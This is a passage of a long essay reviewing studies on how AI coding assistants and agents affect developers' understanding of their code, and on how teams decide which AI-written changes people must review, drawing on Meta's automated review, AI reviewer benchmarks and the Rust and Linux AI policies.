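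The experiment also used a small program, and participants knew it contained faults. In a large system, a developer may spend most of the search working out which of several hundred files to open. That requires knowing how the parts fit together, which hardly mattered in this experiment. The planted faults were slips, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, whereas the refund defect is a mistaken assumption about how customers behave.

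Finally, the participants searched once, in the same session, while a team returns to its code for years. The missing understanding could matter much more to a team, because it would hinder every change. It could also matter less, because a developer who comes back after a year has forgotten part of their own code too, and because nobody ever needs to look at some methods again. The ten minutes saved won't carry over either, because participants used a chat with a fairly small model that the researchers ran on their own hardware, and an agent today would write far more code in that time.

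### Explaining the code afterwards

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, tested whether people could explain their own programs, which is a broader test of understanding than spotting a reversed condition. The 69 participants were mostly students, but included 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI. After each task, an OpenAI model wrote questions about the participant's code, such as where it computed the length of a game or why the participant had chosen a certain approach. Participants could look at the code while they answered, but they couldn't search the web or ask an AI.

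People got much more done with the AI tools. The median program scored 84 out of 100 for completeness with AI and 35 without it. However, the median share of correct answers was 87.5% with AI and 100% without it. People answered about eight questions each, so 87.5% is roughly one wrong answer. In a statistical model that allowed for the task, the person's experience and the length of the program, the estimated drop was about 6 percentage points, with a plausible range from 1 to 11.

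The loss was largest on the task where AI helped most, writing a set of tests from scratch. Median completeness was 100 with AI and 42.5 without, but the average share of correct answers was 55% with AI and 93% without. Only about a dozen students did this task across both groups, so these figures are rough. Bachelor's students, by contrast, answered almost as well with AI (82% on average) as without it (85%). Martin-Lopez and colleagues suggest this was because many of these students had tasks that left little freedom in how to write the code. If they're right, the result fits Naur's account, since a person with few decisions to make misses little by leaving them to an AI.

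People also seemed to finish the programming sooner with AI and to answer more slowly afterwards (a median of 14 minutes against 11). Both differences disappeared when the researchers looked only at the first of each person's two tasks, which nothing earlier in the experiment could have influenced. The fall in correct answers was still present in the first task alone, though only just statistically significant, and it was borderline in a model that allowed the effect to differ between the first and second task.

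The comparison may also be unfair to people who used AI, because their questions covered more complete programs and could have been harder. The statistical model adjusted for the number of lines but not for question difficulty. On the other hand, many people without AI answered every question correctly, so the test may have understated their advantage.

### Carrying on without the agent

People can do badly on questions about their code and still manage to extend it, which is usually what their team needs. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities. In the study, 54 computer science students had up to 50 minutes to build a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a larger board. Some had an agent that edited their files directly. The others had a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only short, generic snippets, so they had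 to write or adapt the code themselves. Because both groups had an AI, the study isolates the effect of writing the code better than a comparison with a group without AI would.

The agent users finished sooner and made more accurate games, but then did much worse on 12 questions about their own code. While answering, they couldn't see their files, only any snippets included in the questions. The gap was more than 0.8 standard deviations, which by convention counts as large. It appeared for three of the four kinds of question, but not for the kind that asked how the page would behave if a given snippet changed.

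Next, all the students had 20 minutes to extend their games using only the chatbot. They had to add another way to win, colour the players' symbols and build a reset button. The former agent users did about as well as the others, or slightly better. They had better code to start from, which seems to have made up for knowing less about it. One of them said that comments in the code showed where to add things, but "having not fully reviewed the code made it much harder to understand everything".

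Balepur and colleagues also estimated that agent users would have done worse than chatbot users if both groups had started from equally good games. This estimate is weaker than the main result because the tools affected how good the first version was, so a chatbot user whose game matched a typical agent user's was probably a stronger programmer. The analysis adjusted for each student's score on a 12-question background quiz, but a quiz that short won't capture every difference in programming ability.

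Better code can make up for weaker understanding in a small game that a student built within the past hour, but it may not in a service with years of history, where a developer can't read the relevant files in 20 minutes.

The agent also made differences between the students harder to see. In the chatbot group, those who knew more about web programming built better first versions. In the agent group, everyone did well regardless of background, but those who knew more still understood their code better. A team lead who sees only that the refund feature works would learn little about whether its developer could repair it.

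### Ways of using AI that preserve learning

These averages combine people who worked very differently. Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked at the differences most closely in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to build two features with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Trio is for asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for something slow. One group had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Both groups then took a quiz they were expecting.

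Anthropic's summary of the experiment reports that participants who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who didn't (a chart in the same summary puts the second figure at about 65%). The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was small enough to be chance. The saving was small partly because several participants spent a lot of time writing to the assistant, up to 11 minutes.

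Shen and Tamkin then used screen recordings to sort the AI users by how they had worked.

| Way of using the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
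| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to debug and check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 in the last three rows averaged about 33%, so half of the AI users accounted for the whole loss in this experiment. The people who asked only about concepts were also faster than everyone except those who had the AI write everything, so learning while using AI did not have to take much more time.

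The two people in the first row are the most interesting for reviewers of agent-written code, since they didn't write the code either. They learned how it worked by asking about it afterwards. But two people can't establish much, and the researchers let participants choose their approach, so those who asked follow-up questions might have learned more anyway.

Two of the other experiments found similar patterns, with the same limitation. Oertel and colleagues' participants took longer to find faults if they had kept more of the AI's lines and had copied more of the task description into their prompts. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, most agent users pasted in the requirements at some point, and those who did averaged 65% on comprehension. The nine students who translated a requirement into specific code terms, for example by naming the page element that should show a message, averaged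 74%, though they had about the same background knowledge as those who pasted.

How the students reviewed the agent's changes seemed to matter too. The seven who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%, while the six who typed the next prompt and let the tool accept the changes automatically averaged 62%. The first group also already knew more about web programming, yet still averaged less than the students who had only the chatbot. The evidence is limited, but it suggests that reading a diff carefully teaches less than writing the code.

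Getting stuck may be part of how people learn from writing code. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the group without AI ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts the quiz later tested. Anthropic suggests these people got better at debugging because they had to resolve the errors themselves. Participants in Oertel and colleagues' study gave a similar explanation, saying their own mistakes had shown them where to look.

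### Memory and felt ownership after two days

All of those tests were straight after the programming. Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, tested people again 48 hours later. They analysed results from 55 computing students, mostly beginners, who had up to half an hour to work on three short problems in C. One group had ChatGPT and the other had Google with its AI features turned off.

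The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the problems, against 69% for the Google group. On questions about what they had just done, the ChatGPT group scored 41% against 53%, and two days later 39% against 52%. The gap hardly changed, so the ChatGPT group seems to have taken in less to begin with rather than forgotten faster. When the researchers asked participants for a single line of code from their own submission, 22 of the 26 people in the Google group could reproduce one accurately straight away, but only 14 of the 29 in the ChatGPT group could.

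The Google group also spent longer on the problems, about 24 minutes compared with 16 for the ChatGPT group, and may have remembered more for that reason. Bergh and Vassar decided not to adjust for time because ChatGPT itself had shortened it, and they say their data can't separate time from depth of engagement. Shen and Tamkin's experiment helps a little, because its two groups took nearly the same time and still differed by 17 points. Total time therefore can't be the whole explanation, although the AI users spent some of theirs writing prompts rather than working on the code.

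Felt ownership fell along with memory. On average, students who used ChatGPT regarded 44.6% of the submitted code as their own, against 80.8% in the Google group. When asked how strongly they felt the code was theirs, they averaged 2.92 on a five-point scale, against 4.30. The percentages partly reflect who actually wrote the code, since 15 of the 29 ChatGPT users pasted in the problem and accepted the solution, while the other 14 wrote code themselves and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. The answers varied widely, so the 44.6% average probably combines students who claimed most of the code with students who claimed almost none.

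Mali, Leinonen and Edwards (2026), in *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience*, cite a psychological theory that explains why the feeling of ownership might fade. According to the theory, people come to regard something as theirs by controlling it, getting to know it closely and putting something of themselves into it. An agent can reduce all three at once. The 48 programmers they surveyed reported less control over code and design, and less deep focus, when they worked with AI. The differences were larger for those with at least five years of experience. The researchers did not check these self-reports against how the programmers actually work.

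Reading the generated code may restore some of the feeling of ownership. In Pinto and colleagues' survey of students who built applications with agents, the median student had read only 30% of the generated code before saving it to the project. Students who had read more felt more ownership (a correlation of 0.43) and said they knew the code better (0.35), unlike students who had made more of the commits. The influence could run the other way, since people may read more of a project they already care about.

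### When the loss doesn't appear

Some researchers found no clear loss. Oertel and colleagues summarise two small experiments. Alakmeh and colleagues (2026) studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between working with and without AI, though participants largely steered by the AI did well only while they had it. Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, studied 15 people working on existing code. GitHub's Copilot assistant improved their performance but not their comprehension, and those who frequently stopped to verify the work understood the code better. Bergh and Vassar cite an early experiment in which AI help made no significant difference to what beginners learning Python retained, either immediately or a week later.

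These results don't conflict much with the others. Oertel and colleagues tested each of 35 people under every condition and found a difference that was only just significant, so an experiment with 15 or 21 people could easily miss a difference of the same size. The average also depends on who happens to take part if half the AI users engage with the code and half do not, as in Shen and Tamkin's experiment. Qiao and colleagues' participants were adding to code that other people had written, so those without Copilot did not have an author's knowledge of it either.

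The largest experiment of the group, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), needs a different explanation. It recruited 151 people, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, 76 of them added a feature to a Java web application, some with AI assistants and some without. In the second, the other 75 each received one of these solutions at random and developed it further without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of code in how long the second group took or in the quality of what they produced.

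This offers limited reassurance about the code. With 75 people, the second phase could reliably detect only fairly large differences, and would have missed a medium-sized one more than 40% of the time. The first phase ran mostly in late 2024, before coding agents were common, so a developer was still closely involved in writing each solution. Borg and colleagues also point to a later study of 806 GitHub projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor. The projects grew much faster, but their code became considerably more complex and drew more warnings from automatic checks.

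Even a perfectly precise null result here would be compatible with the findings above. Nobody in either group of the second phase had written the code they were changing, so Borg and colleagues measured how easily a newcomer can take over AI-assisted code. The other experiments measured what the person who produced the code knows about it. Code can be clean and well organised even if the person who prompted for it can't explain it.

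Oertel and colleagues' results suggest that someone who uses AI to write code falls between a true author and a stranger to the code. On their small tasks, people who had used the AI chat were about a sixth of the way from author to stranger in the time they needed to find a fault, and about two-fifths of the way in the share of faults they found. A developer who hands an agent a whole feature and reads little of the result is probably closer to a stranger than they were.

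How much this affects the invoicing team depends on who maintains refunds next year. If a newcomer has replaced the original developer, Borg and colleagues' result suggests that it may not matter much whether the original developer wrote the feature by hand or with an assistant. But if the original developer is still there and had an agent write the code, they will know it less well than if they had written it themselves.

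## Deciding which changes a person must understand

After an agent has written the refund feature, someone can still study the code until they could explain and repair it. That may take an afternoon, during which the agent can produce several more changes of the same size. A team therefore has to choose which changes someone will study in full, which will get a brief check, and which only automated tools will review. In a brief check, a person confirms that the change does what they asked for and affects nothing else, without following every line.

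### More code than reviewers can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged, with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers each opened about 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and about 44 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

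| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A substantive human review (with a written comment) | 39% | 21% |
| Only a silent approval (no written comment) | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, and 21% of them received a substantive review, so people did about 1.7 times as many substantive reviews. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of the new one. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

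A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and had nothing to add, but a team should track the share of such approvals over time. The company also set no limit on spending for AI tools, so the shift was probably larger there than at most companies.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per change rose by 105.9% in one year and changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these imply roughly three times as many lines per developer. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents and reports that the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours is falling.

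In a November 2026 survey, LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe about AI-written code (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). Of these, 82% said developers still manually review most or all of it before merging. However, 58% said they understand the code's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. In the same survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, a finding that benefits the survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. Sonar, which also sells code-checking tools, surveyed over 1,100 developers and found that only 48% always verify AI-written code before committing it.

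Many reviews are therefore already brief checks, whether or not anyone decided they should be. In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny, and only 14% said their organisation had clear standards for reviewing AI-written code and applied them consistently.

### What a flat revert rate can show

At the company that He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Reverts per developer rose an estimated 1.4 times, while pull requests per developer rose 1.8 times. If thinner review had let many more bad changes through, one might expect that share to have risen.

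This is fairly good evidence against a sudden, large increase in changes so broken that people had to revert them. It also fits the view that human review never prevented many reverts, which is plausible because few review comments in Bacchelli and Bird's study concerned defects. However, AI models and automated reviewers improved over the same period, so reverts might have fallen further if people had kept reviewing as before.

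A revert also happens only if someone notices the fault and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. Suppose a customer complains about the refund defect three weeks after release. By then other code may depend on the refund feature, so the team will probably correct the faulty line and leave the rest in place. Because this counts as a bug fix, it doesn't raise the revert rate.

Bug fixes per developer at the company rose the most, to 2.6 times their earlier number, while new features rose to 2.1 times theirs. He and colleagues can't tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones. They found that after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the test misses fixes by other people and faults that take longer to appear. Counting reverts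 or fixes also can't show whether anyone at the company understands the code.

### Working out when a review pays

A careful reading is worth doing if *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*, the rule from the discussion of complacency. Here *p* is the chance of a serious fault, *d* the chance that the reader finds it, *L* the loss avoided and *c* the cost of reading. The figures below are invented.

Suppose the refund change has a 1 in 10 chance of containing a serious fault, and that a missed fault would cost 200 hours of repairs, repayments and apologies. The expert needs three hours to read the change and would find half of such faults. The reading saves

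0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10 hours

on average, so it is clearly worth three. It would still pay, just about, if the chance of a fault were only a third as high.

The newcomer also needs three hours, but would find only one in ten of these faults, because most of them depend on how customers behave. This reading saves 0.1 × 0.1 × 200 = 2 hours, less than the three it takes. Asking a newcomer to read carefully is therefore a poor use of time if the aim is to find faults, even though they may work as hard as the expert.

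Now suppose an AI reviewer goes first and the developer fixes what it finds, which removes 60% of the serious faults. The chance that one remains is 4%, and the expert's reading saves 4 hours, only slightly more than it takes. If the remaining faults are also harder to see, so that the expert finds only 30% of them, the saving drops to 2.4 hours, which is less than the reading takes. A team might reasonably conclude that it should stop reading changes like the refund feature once automated review is good enough.

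The result is different for a throwaway script. Suppose an office worker asks an agent for a script to rename 300 scanned invoices and plans to run it once, on a copy of the folder. The script has a 1 in 5 chance of containing a fault, which would waste half an hour. Reading the script takes 15 minutes and has a 50% chance of catching a fault if there is one. Reading it would therefore save an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 minutes, less than the 15 it takes, so the worker should run the script without reading it and check the result.

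If the script runs on the only copy of the invoices, a fault might waste 20 hours. The same 15-minute reading then saves two hours on average, so it is well worth doing. Copying the folder first is better still, because it takes a minute and reduces the loss even if no one would have spotted the fault.

### Someone who can repair it later

The rule counts only the faults that a reader finds before the merge. But a person who has studied the refund code can also repair it during an outage, or see at once where a second currency belongs. To include this, let *n* be the number of times someone will have to repair or change the code, *S* the time saved on each occasion if a person who understands it is available, and *r* the chance that this person is still on the team and remembers enough. The reading is then worth doing if

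*p* × *d* × *L* + *n* × *r* × *S* > *c*.

Suppose the team expects to work on refunds four times in the next two years, understanding saves three hours each time, and *r* is one half. The new term adds 4 × 0.5 × 3 = 6 hours. The newcomer's reading is now worth 8 hours instead of 2, much more than the time it takes. The expert's reading after an AI review is also worthwhile again. For the throwaway script, *n* is zero, so the answer stays the same.

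The new term is easy to overestimate because people forget code, and the experiments on learning suggest that reading a diff teaches less than writing the code. A second person who understands the same code also adds less than the first, except as a backup when the first is away.

Judging changes one at a time can also leave a team with code that nobody understands. Suppose an agent makes forty small changes to the refund code in a year, none of them worth half an hour of anyone's time. If nobody reads any of them, by the end of the year nobody knows how refunds work. A team can avoid this by deciding which parts of its system someone must always be able to repair, and making sure that one person keeps up with every change to each of those parts, including the small ones.

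### Stakes, reversibility, tests and lifespan

Nobody will estimate seven quantities for every pull request, but four questions cover most of what matters:

- How much harm could a fault do?
- Could the team undo it?
- How fully can tests establish that the result is right?
- How long will people depend on the code?

The invoicing team might sort its work like this.

| Change | Harm from a fault | Undoing it | What tests can establish | Lifespan | Human attention |
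|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial refunds | Customers lose money | Hard after payments go out | Only the cases someone thought of | Years | Full understanding |
| One-off move of all balances to a new database | Customers lose money | Very hard | Old and new balances can be compared | One run | Full understanding |
| New column in a weekly internal report | A confusing meeting | Run the report again | Totals can be compared with the accounts | Months | Brief check |
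| Renaming a variable in 40 files | The program won't start | Revert | Nearly everything | Years | Automated review only |

The script for the database move is throwaway code, like the renaming script, but its short life matters much less than the fact that the team can't easily undo its effects. The renamed variable will stay in the code for years, but there is nothing to understand about it.

Sorting changes by what they affect is safer than sorting them by size, because deleting a single line can remove the check against duplicate payments. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, access rules, database structure or interfaces that other teams use should go to an engineer who owns that area, regardless of who wrote them. A pull request that combines a renamed variable with new refund logic needs the attention that the refund logic requires,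 unless its author splits it.

### Where automated review is enough

Meta already merges many changes that no person reviews. Its system, RADAR, first sorts them by origin. Some come from a fixed program that makes the same mechanical edit in many places. Once people approve such a program, its edits don't need individual review.

At Meta, each edit written by a language model must pass three checks. First, fixed rules exclude certain edits, including those to code subject to US financial-reporting law. Next, a statistical model estimates the risk that the edit will cause a production incident and holds back the riskier ones. Finally, another language model reads the edit and can approve it only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 and everything in the edit belongs to a category Meta considers safe, such as removing unused code or adding log messages.

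If the edit came from one of Meta's standard instructions for its coding agent, that instruction must also have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and RADAR can merge only a limited number of edits from it each day. Approved edits wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. The refund feature would almost certainly go to a human reviewer because it adds new business logic.

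RADAR had merged 331,720 changes by the time of the paper. Reviewers and authors reverted them a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR accepts only changes that look safe, which would cause fewer incidents no matter who reviewed them, so these rates don't show that it reviews code better than people do. To measure the effect of removing human review, Meta could send a random sample of eligible changes to people and compare the outcomes. In a footnote, Adams and colleagues report that experts examined all the incidents and apparently judged that a human reviewer would have caught none of them. This evidence is more relevant, although it relies on hindsight.

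RADAR saves time. The paper reports a reduction of "over 330%" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible as written. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes this to mean 3.3 times faster, or a cut of about 70%. Adams and colleagues also note that human review spreads knowledge, and warn that the trade-off could become less favourable as Meta automates more reviews.

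### What automated review misses

How much a team can leave to an AI reviewer depends on what the reviewer overlooks. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected bugs that people had found and fixed in 98 open-source projects. They gave AI reviewers the 1,000 pull requests that had introduced these bugs, without telling them that there was anything to find. The original reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and people had found the rest only afterwards.

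The best reviewer, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug among its five most important comments 71.9% of the time, at an average cost of $2.97. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging and 64.2% of those that people had missed. An Anthropic model released five months earlier scored 47.7% overall, so newer models probably do better.

At three dollars, an automated review makes sense for nearly every change that matters at all. But the benchmark doesn't count false alarms, which take up people's time, and it can't include bugs that nobody has found yet. AI comments can also affect what a human reviewer looks at.

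AI reviewers did worse on large pull requests and on those that mixed several kinds of file. Their odds of catching a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when finding it required other files, knowledge of the project or running the program. Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 pull requests from two very large repositories inside one company, and performance fell by up to 25.5%. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. That difference accounted for about a fifth of the drop.

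Across all runs, the reviewing models opened the file that contained the bug 95.6% of the time but identified the bug only 56.2% of the time. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in just 8% of their steps. In one case, every model approved a faulty condition because a comment in the code and the pull request's description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. When an agent has written the code, the comments and the description, all three can contain the same mistake.

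These reviewers are likely to miss defects like the refund one. It is in a 600-line change, and the line that files refunds by date looks wrong only to someone who knows that a customer may return goods twice in one day. A team could include this fact in the AI reviewer's instructions, but only if someone on the team knows it and realises that it matters.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and the best AI reviewer would together catch 82.1% of the bugs in their benchmark. They assume that people find all the bugs in one half and none in the other, because they chose the bugs that way, so the estimate is of little use for predicting how much a particular human reviewer would add. They conclude that teams can leave only narrow, low-consequence changes entirely to AI, and that an accountable person should decide on the rest.

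### Letting tests replace reading

Some programmers rely on tests instead of review by people or AI. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) describes one, Peter Steinberger, who ran about a hundred agents on a single project without stopping to read the code they wrote.

Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, supports this approach better. In 2026, with one engineer supervising Claude, he moved about 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. That is about 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person can study, so confidence in a port done this fast has to come mostly from tests.

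A port is well suited to this because the old program shows what the new one should do. Anyone can give both the same input and compare the results. The refund feature has no earlier version to compare with, and its tests passed because nobody had thought to test two refunds on one day.

The invoicing team could still get more out of tests by having a program generate thousands of random sequences of refunds and check each time that the balance equals the invoice minus everything refunded. If some sequences included two refunds on the same day, this would expose the defect without anyone reading the 600 lines. Someone would have to know what the balance should be, but that is much less to understand than the whole change. Even very thorough tests, though, would not show anyone on the team where to add a second currency.

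### One person for every change

Storey suggested the opposite approach in her post on cognitive debt. She wrote that teams "may wish to require" that at least one person fully understands each AI-written change before it ships. She offered this as an example, without experimental evidence. Its main advantage is that nobody has to predict which changes will matter. A team that sorts changes into classes will sometimes misclassify one, and may not find out until the code fails and nobody can repair it.

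Reviewers would struggle to find the time to follow Storey's rule. At the company that He and colleagues examined, they would have had to study 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, each of them larger. The rule would also apply to the renamed variable, where there is almost nothing to learn. A team that applies it to every change must either merge less code or accept that people will claim to understand changes they have only skimmed.

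The Rust programming language project chose to accept less AI-written code. Its *LLM Usage Policy*, which five teams adopted for the main repository, requires both the author and the reviewer of an AI-written change to commit to fully understanding it. The author must find a willing reviewer before opening the pull request, and must test every edge case that either of them can think of. An AI review can't replace a human one. If more than half of the pull requests merged in six weeks are AI-written, the teams stop merging such changes for at least ten days.

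The Rust project generally does not accept AI-written changes to its most critical code, where a fault could break the language's safety guarantees. Established members may make exceptions, but the policy strongly discourages them because AI is good at producing plausible code and such faults are hard to test for. An invoicing company could similarly have people write the code that moves money.

Nelson (2026), who wrote the original version of the policy, explains in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* why the teams wanted one. They had 1,281 open pull requests and too few reviewers. Reviewers could also no longer assume that somebody had worked on and understood a pull request because it was polished and well tested. Nelson accepts that the teams can't enforce every rule, but the policy is meant to make people choose between following the rules and knowingly breaking them.

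### Who has to answer for AI-written code

Linux kernel contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit, according to the project's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. If a contributor can't, maintainers may reject the contribution without detailed review. Maintainers can also ask for extra testing or a fuller explanation, and the more of the code a tool generated, the more scrutiny contributors should expect. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* adds that only a human may certify that a contribution meets the project's legal terms, and that this person must review all the AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it.

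This gives the work of understanding the code to the person who saved time by using AI, which seems fair when reviewers are scarce volunteers. In a company, the submitter and the reviewer are often on the same team, so the team spends the time either way and needs to decide who is best placed to learn the code.

Amazon introduced two-person review for critical systems in 2026. If one reviewer finds half of the serious faults, a second who independently finds half would raise the share to 75%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same things, so a second reviewer is most useful if they know something the first doesn't. Two newcomers, for example, could both accept the line in the refund change that files refunds by date. In Skitka's flight experiment, a second crew member made no difference to the errors.

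Most large open-source projects don't seem to have a written AI policy yet. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a count by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required people to disclose AI use.

Disclosure helps a reviewer decide how closely to look, but a contributor can disclose their use of AI without understanding the code. Linux developers have argued about how much detail is useful in a disclosure. Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, proposed no longer requiring contributors to name the specific model, because this advertised commercial products and added little information. According to the email that circulated his proposal, at least one maintainer had been removing the disclosure labels altogether.

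People within a company may also disagree about who is responsible. LeadDev asked its respondents who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those respondents, 48% chose the person who requested the change and 14% chose the person who approved it. If the invoicing team lets agents merge code this way, it should decide who is accountable beforehand, because the person who asked for partial refunds may be a product manager who can't read the code.

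## Shaping a change so that it can be read

Suppose the invoicing team has decided that one developer must fully understand the refund change. That developer still has to read 600 lines in 14 files, which GitHub lists alphabetically. The agent could have split the same code into smaller pieces, separating unrelated edits or putting the riskiest file first. Rearranging finished code is tedious for a person, but an agent can do it in minutes.

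### How large and how mixed agents' changes are

Most agent-written pull requests are not huge. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code in early 2025 with 567 that the same developers made without it. Both groups changed a median of two files, but the median number of lines added was 48 with Claude Code and 24 without it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests from five agents with 2,275 from people and reported that most of the differences were small in practice.

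Watanabe and colleagues sorted a sample of pull requests by hand and found that 39.9% of the Claude Code pull requests had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of the other pull requests. Often the second purpose was only to add tests, which few reviewers would mind. Refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) is more of a problem when it comes with a new feature, because the reviewer has to work out which edits should change the program's behaviour.

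Long tasks produce much larger changes. Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, collected 131 changes that an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 had built up over several rounds of work. The median change touched seven files and added 350 lines. They were looking for large, mixed changes, so these aren't typical, but reviewers struggle with changes of this kind. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects merged larger agent-written changes less often.

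### Size and reading speed

The familiar advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time comes from a software vendor's study at Cisco in the 2000s, which is now mainly of historical interest. According to AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, reviewers found far fewer faults per line once a change exceeded 200 lines. This doesn't prove that they read large changes badly. A post on mikeconley.ca points out that if a reviewer finds faults at a steady rate and tires after about an hour, they will find fewer faults per line in a large change anyway.

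Some even older figures fit that objection. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites a 1991 study of code inspections, which are formal reviews. The last column here is the product of the first two.

| Lines read per hour | Errors found per 100 lines | Errors found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3.7 | 5.6 |
| 450 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| 750 | 0.8 | 6.0 |

Inspectors found about six errors an hour at any reading speed, so those who read faster covered more code but missed more errors. At these rates, they would find about 22 errors in a 600-line change if they spent four hours on it, but 5 if they spent 48 minutes. The table exaggerates the effect of speed if inspectors also read faster when the code was good. In a later comparison, at an organisation described in *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020), developers who reviewed their own code at over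 700 lines an hour found 14% of the defects, while colleagues who read a little over 200 lines an hour found 68%. This comparison may also exaggerate the effect of speed, because the colleagues hadn't written the code.

If time per line is what matters, splitting a change helps only if the reviewer then reads more slowly. Size limits are therefore rules of thumb. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) quotes Google's guidance that 100 lines is usually reasonable and 1,000 usually too large.

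The number of files may also matter. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests and found that each additional file lowered the odds of any one file receiving a comment by about 8.7%. Going from two files to fourteen would cut those odds to about a third. Some of this drop is harmless, since large changes include many files that need no comment. However, *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect when the change touched more directories, and the number of directories predicted misses better than any other factor in the model.

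Rahman and colleagues found that over 60% of files from pull requests with two or three files later appeared to contain a missed bug, against 35% of files from pull requests with ten. They suggest that a very small change can leave out context the reviewer needs. The evidence is weak, because they counted a file as faulty whenever the next pull request to touch it was a bug fix, and 57% of all files met that criterion. Files that people often fix may simply tend to appear in small pull requests.

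### Separating purposes

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting directly. They asked 28 developers and students to review about 100 lines of changes to a small arcade game. The change gave an enemy new behaviour and also refactored a method that all the enemies used. Half the participants received one pull request and half received two, one for each purpose. The researchers had planted three faults, so each group of 14 could find up to 42 in total.

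| | One mixed pull request | Two separate pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 min 13 s | 13 min 22 s |

Only the difference in false alarms was statistically significant. People with separate pull requests opened more of the related files, which may be why they raised fewer false alarms. They took longer to find their second fault (a median of 375 seconds against 222), perhaps because they had to switch to the other pull request. But so few people found a second fault that this difference could be due to chance.

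So the experiment gives no sign that splitting helps people find more faults. Splitting might still help with 600 lines, since 100 lines are manageable even when mixed. With groups of 14, the experiment could also detect only large differences. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Tao and Kim, in which people answered questions about a mixed change more accurately when they saw it in separate groups of related edits.

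Separating changes also helps after the review. If the refund feature goes wrong, the team can undo it without losing an unrelated fix the agent made while building it.

### The order of files

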